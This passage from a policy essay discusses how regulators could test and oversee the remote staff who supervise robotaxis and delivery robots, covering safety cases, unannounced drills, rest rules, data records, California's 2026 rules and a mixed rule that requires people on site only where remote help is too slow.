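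1. whether the communication network is good enough;
2. how the vehicle reduces the risk if communication fails;
3. cybersecurity;
4. the design and functions of the workstation;
5. how secure the operations centre is;
6. what training staff receive;
7. the company's checks on the health, fitness and background of its staff;
8. how staff stay alert and how often they rest;
9. checks that vehicles are roadworthy;
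10. procedures for dealing with incidents.

The fifth matter is important because if a fire alarm empties the control room, every vehicle loses its supervisor at once. The evacuation plan therefore has to keep the vehicles safe as well as the staff.

The Commission wrote this list for remote driving, where someone is already at the controls, and calls it far from definitive. A robotaxi company should also have to state how many vehicles may need one person's attention at once in the worst hour, and how anyone would notice a problem that a vehicle had not reported.

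A safety case shows how well a company reasons about its operation, but it doesn't measure how well its staff perform. The company also chooses the evidence, and in California it files only a description of the case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". Requiring only a description is reasonable, since an agency that received everything might read very little of it, but it makes weak evidence easier to hide.

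Companies can also mislead regulators. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes claims that Cruise paused its video of the 2023 collision before the part where the car dragged a woman. The Law Commission proposes making it a crime to misrepresent or leave out safety information in a safety case. That should deter companies from lying, but not from sincerely overestimating how safe their systems are.

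Nearly everyone who answered the Commission's consultation supported safety cases. Their support shows that the industry and safety groups accept the idea, but it isn't evidence that safety cases prevent crashes.

### Timing answers and staging faults

Rules can measure delay directly by setting a response-time limit. California requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Without that condition, a company could meet the limit by picking up quickly and putting the caller on hold. But an employee who understands the situation may still be unable to move the vehicle, so a better rule would measure the time until it is out of the way.

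California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company's safety case to describe response times for requests from its vehicles. The safety case must also give the average and maximum latency and explain how the company tested that its operation can tolerate them. These requirements set no maximum for response times or latency, so the DMV has to judge each company's figures.

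A drill with a staged fault can test at once whether a person notices a problem, understands it and acts on it. A regulator could, for example, send an agent a recorded scene of a school bus with its stop arms out and ask whether the signals are active, without sending the answer to a real car. Anthropic's test of approval requests and the test-track experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues worked similarly, and both exposed failures that an inspection of the equipment would have missed. These results are good evidence that staged faults reveal failures, but not that repeated drills make people better at catching faults.

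One drill proves very little, because staff who miss half of all faults will pass it half the time. If every drill has the same chance *p* of failure, and the results are independent, then

chance of passing *n* drills in a row = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A company needs 59 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that its staff miss fewer than one fault in twenty, and 299 in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

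Companies could cheat by warning staff of a test, putting their best people on shift or teaching the answers, so the regulator should choose the time and keep the scenarios secret. California's rules call for companies to describe how they test their incident-handling plans, with simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as suggested methods. A company can run all of these itself and tell its staff about them in advance.

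Drills also need to match the job the company claims its staff do. A drill for supervisors has to include a car doing something wrong without requesting help, because a drill that begins with a request only tests whether staff can decide what to do when asked. In a pool where nobody watches the cars between requests, everyone would fail the supervisors' drill. The company would then have to show that its software can handle such events alone, or stop claiming that people supervise the cars.

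### Training and rest

Training records show what a company has taught, but not what its staff can do. In California, remote drivers must have held a valid licence for three years and have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten. They also need certification for each type of remote driving task, with assessments that test whether they are ready to perform it. But the company designs both the course and the assessment, so it can make them easy. An unannounced drill is a useful check on whether certified drivers can do the task.

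Other industries have stricter rest rules than most remote driving. The Law Commission notes that British air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two hours of work. Safety-critical staff in railway control centres must have a break of 10 to 15 minutes every two hours by day and every hour at night. In California, remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. According to the California State Assembly paper, the new rules set no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles, even though the state limits taxi drivers' hours.

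It may also be better to schedule breaks by the number of requests handled than by hours. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more requests. A remote assistant who spent 30 seconds on each request could reach 50 in 25 minutes. The decline might be smaller for robotaxi requests, which differ from coding requests, but regulators could ask companies to look for it in their records before settling on a break every two hours. Regulators should also check whether assistants rest during breaks or spend them answering customers' questions.

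### Records and public reports

Germany's road traffic act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data such as latency and outside commands. The act lets the federal motor transport authority share non-personal data with universities for research, and it lets people with a legal claim after an accident demand the data they need. This access makes it more likely that someone will read a record that shows problems.

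These data would show that an agent sent a wrong answer, but the list does not expressly include what was on the agent's screen. The keeper is required to store data only after certain events, so a company could keep its record short by defining near misses narrowly. California's deployment rules define a recorder that captures data about the vehicle's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision, so it would have captured nothing in the Austin school bus incident, which did not involve a crash.

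Public reports are easier to use but can create bad incentives. California used to require companies to report every "disengagement" in testing, meaning each time the automated driving was switched off because of a failure or for safety. The DMV dropped this requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The reports also gave companies a reason to discourage cautious test drivers from taking over.

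California's replacement reports cover hard braking, system failures, mileage and "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, either in person or remotely. The report must include how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, among other details. Immobilization reports are more useful than a disengagement count, but they leave out cars that block a lane for several minutes and then drive on by themselves. Most of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended that way, so the company would have had to report fewer than 64 of them under the new definition.

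None of these reports includes how often remote assistants answer a request or how often they are wrong. California will learn about remote assistance mainly from cases where an assistant fails to get a car moving, and may not hear about cases where an assistant gets a car moving that should have stayed where it was.

### California's definitions of remote staff

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of these rules on 28 April 2026. The final text largely follows SAE's distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. A remote assistant can give the vehicle information or advice, set it new goals, or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal-risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the requirements for both roles to commercial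 services as well as tests.

The marked-up draft in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) replaces the older role of "remote operator", who "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle". Under the draft, the assistant no longer gives a command to reach a minimal-risk condition but alerts the software that it needs to reach one. The DMV says it revised both definitions to match SAE's standard after the industry complained.

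The new definitions don't make clear whether a remote supervisor counts as a remote driver. The rules count monitoring the road as part of the driving task, so someone who watches a car in order to intervene is arguably a remote driver. But the examples in the definition are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear, and a company could argue that a person who only watches does none of these.

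California defines remote assistants as advisers, but according to the Assembly paper, they must also be able to immobilize the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. The state therefore requires them to have direct access to at least a stop command. They need a valid driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign one is enough, so they can work abroad.

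The rules also lift a ban on driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Before commercial use, a company must test such a vehicle for 500,000 miles with a driver on board and another 500,000 without one. Lorries may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the roads are on a direct route between places such as depots. Their remote drivers must meet commercial licensing standards and undergo drug and alcohol testing. However, completing the test miles does not prove that the company's remote staff can supervise.

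Federal rules offer much less. Senator Markey's staff found no federal latency standard. The IIHS has requested changes to crash reports, and there is a proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, but neither would set any standard for remote staff.

### Three rules for one delivery robot

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery robot that weighs 40 kilograms and travels along pavements at 6 kilometres an hour. A city could adopt any of these rules:

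- **Presence:** The robot may move only while an attendant walks within two metres of it.
- **Direct access:** The robot may move only while a named person, on site or over a link, can steer and stop it.
- **Supervision capacity:** The robot may operate only where the company has shown, in unannounced drills, that a person on duty will notice each listed hazard and end it before it causes harm.

| Rule | Unsafe operation it lets through | Safe operation it forbids |
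|---|---|---|
| Presence | An attendant reads messages while the robot rolls into a road | A robot crosses an empty campus at night and stops for every obstacle, with remote help available in seconds |
| Direct access | One person can stop 200 robots but is watching none of them | A robot loses its signal under a bridge and carries on slowly to a safe stopping place |
| Supervision capacity | The robot's cable trips a pedestrian, a hazard that nobody listed | A robot reliably stops for children by itself, but no supervisor could react in time |

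The last case in the table follows from the robot's speed of 6 kilometres an hour, or about 1.7 metres a second. If a remote supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react and the link adds half a second, the robot travels 3.3 metres before it starts to brake. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes moderately (2 metres per second squared) can stop it in about one metre. If a child steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the software can therefore stop the robot in time. The remote supervisor can't, and an attendant probably couldn't either, since the robot would travel 2.5 metres while the attendant reacted.

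The supervision rule, read literally, would therefore ban a robot because people are slower than its software. The city could fix this by requiring human supervision only for hazards that people can deal with in time, and by requiring separate proof that the software can handle the rest.

### Requiring presence only where remote help is too slow

A mixed rule would start with tasks instead of job titles. For each task, the company would state how much time there is before harm occurs, and measure how long its remote staff take to do the task in their busiest hour, including queueing time. If they are fast enough, remote supervision would be sufficient. If not, the company would have to show that the software can do the task, or provide somebody who has more direct access or is on the spot. If none of these would work in time, the system should not operate there.

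| Task for the delivery robot | Time available | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way round a bin on a wide pavement | Several minutes | Remote assistance |
| Stop for a child who steps out 1.5 metres ahead | Under a second | Software that passes its own tests |
| Back away from a doorway during an evacuation | Perhaps 20 seconds | Remote staff who can drive the robot, if drills show they are fast enough |
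| Lift the robot off tram tracks after a wheel breaks | Four minutes until the next tram | Somebody close enough to lift it in time, or a route that avoids the tracks |

The tram tracks are a better reason to require presence than a general belief that having people on site is safer, because a remote operator cannot lift a robot off the tracks, however good the link is. But the city only needs somebody close to the tracks, so an attendant does not have to accompany the robot for the whole journey.

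One objection to drills is their cost. If a robotaxi company had to pass 59 drills for each of 20 kinds of event in each of five cities, it would need 5,900 drills, which at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,000 hours of staff time. Putting a monitor in each of Waymo's 3,000 cars would take about three times as much staff time in a single hour of service. Staging the faults would make the drills more expensive, but probably not enough to make them cost more than the monitors. For a company with ten delivery robots, however, 59 drills per event could cost more than paying attendants. A city could let small companies use attendants instead, as long as it drills them too, because attendants can also be inattentive.

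Complexity is a more serious problem, because the time available depends on the place, the traffic and the hour, and companies will dispute the estimates. Regulators could set one time limit for each of a few simple categories of place, such as railway tracks, junctions, traffic lanes and places away from traffic. California's restriction on lorries on slow local roads is similarly crude, but a police officer can check it without asking for data. Such limits would rule out some safe operations, but a company with evidence that its operation was safe could apply for an exemption.

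Enforcement would probably be uneven too. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV has taken action against only two companies since it first authorised these vehicles. The state's new system of notices also depends heavily on the companies. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury. The police do not have to send a copy, it is unclear how the DMV would learn of a missing notice, and the rules specify no penalty. Under a mixed rule, a large city might run its own drills while a small town relied on the company's word. A state or national team could test companies everywhere and publish the results for towns without inspectors.

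California's new rules give the DMV a useful way to respond to a failed drill. Before 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which may be one reason it rarely acted. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle under certain conditions. For instance, if remote staff repeatedly failed drills at dark traffic lights, the DMV could bar the company's cars from areas with power cuts, or require a person in each car there, until the staff or the software passed.
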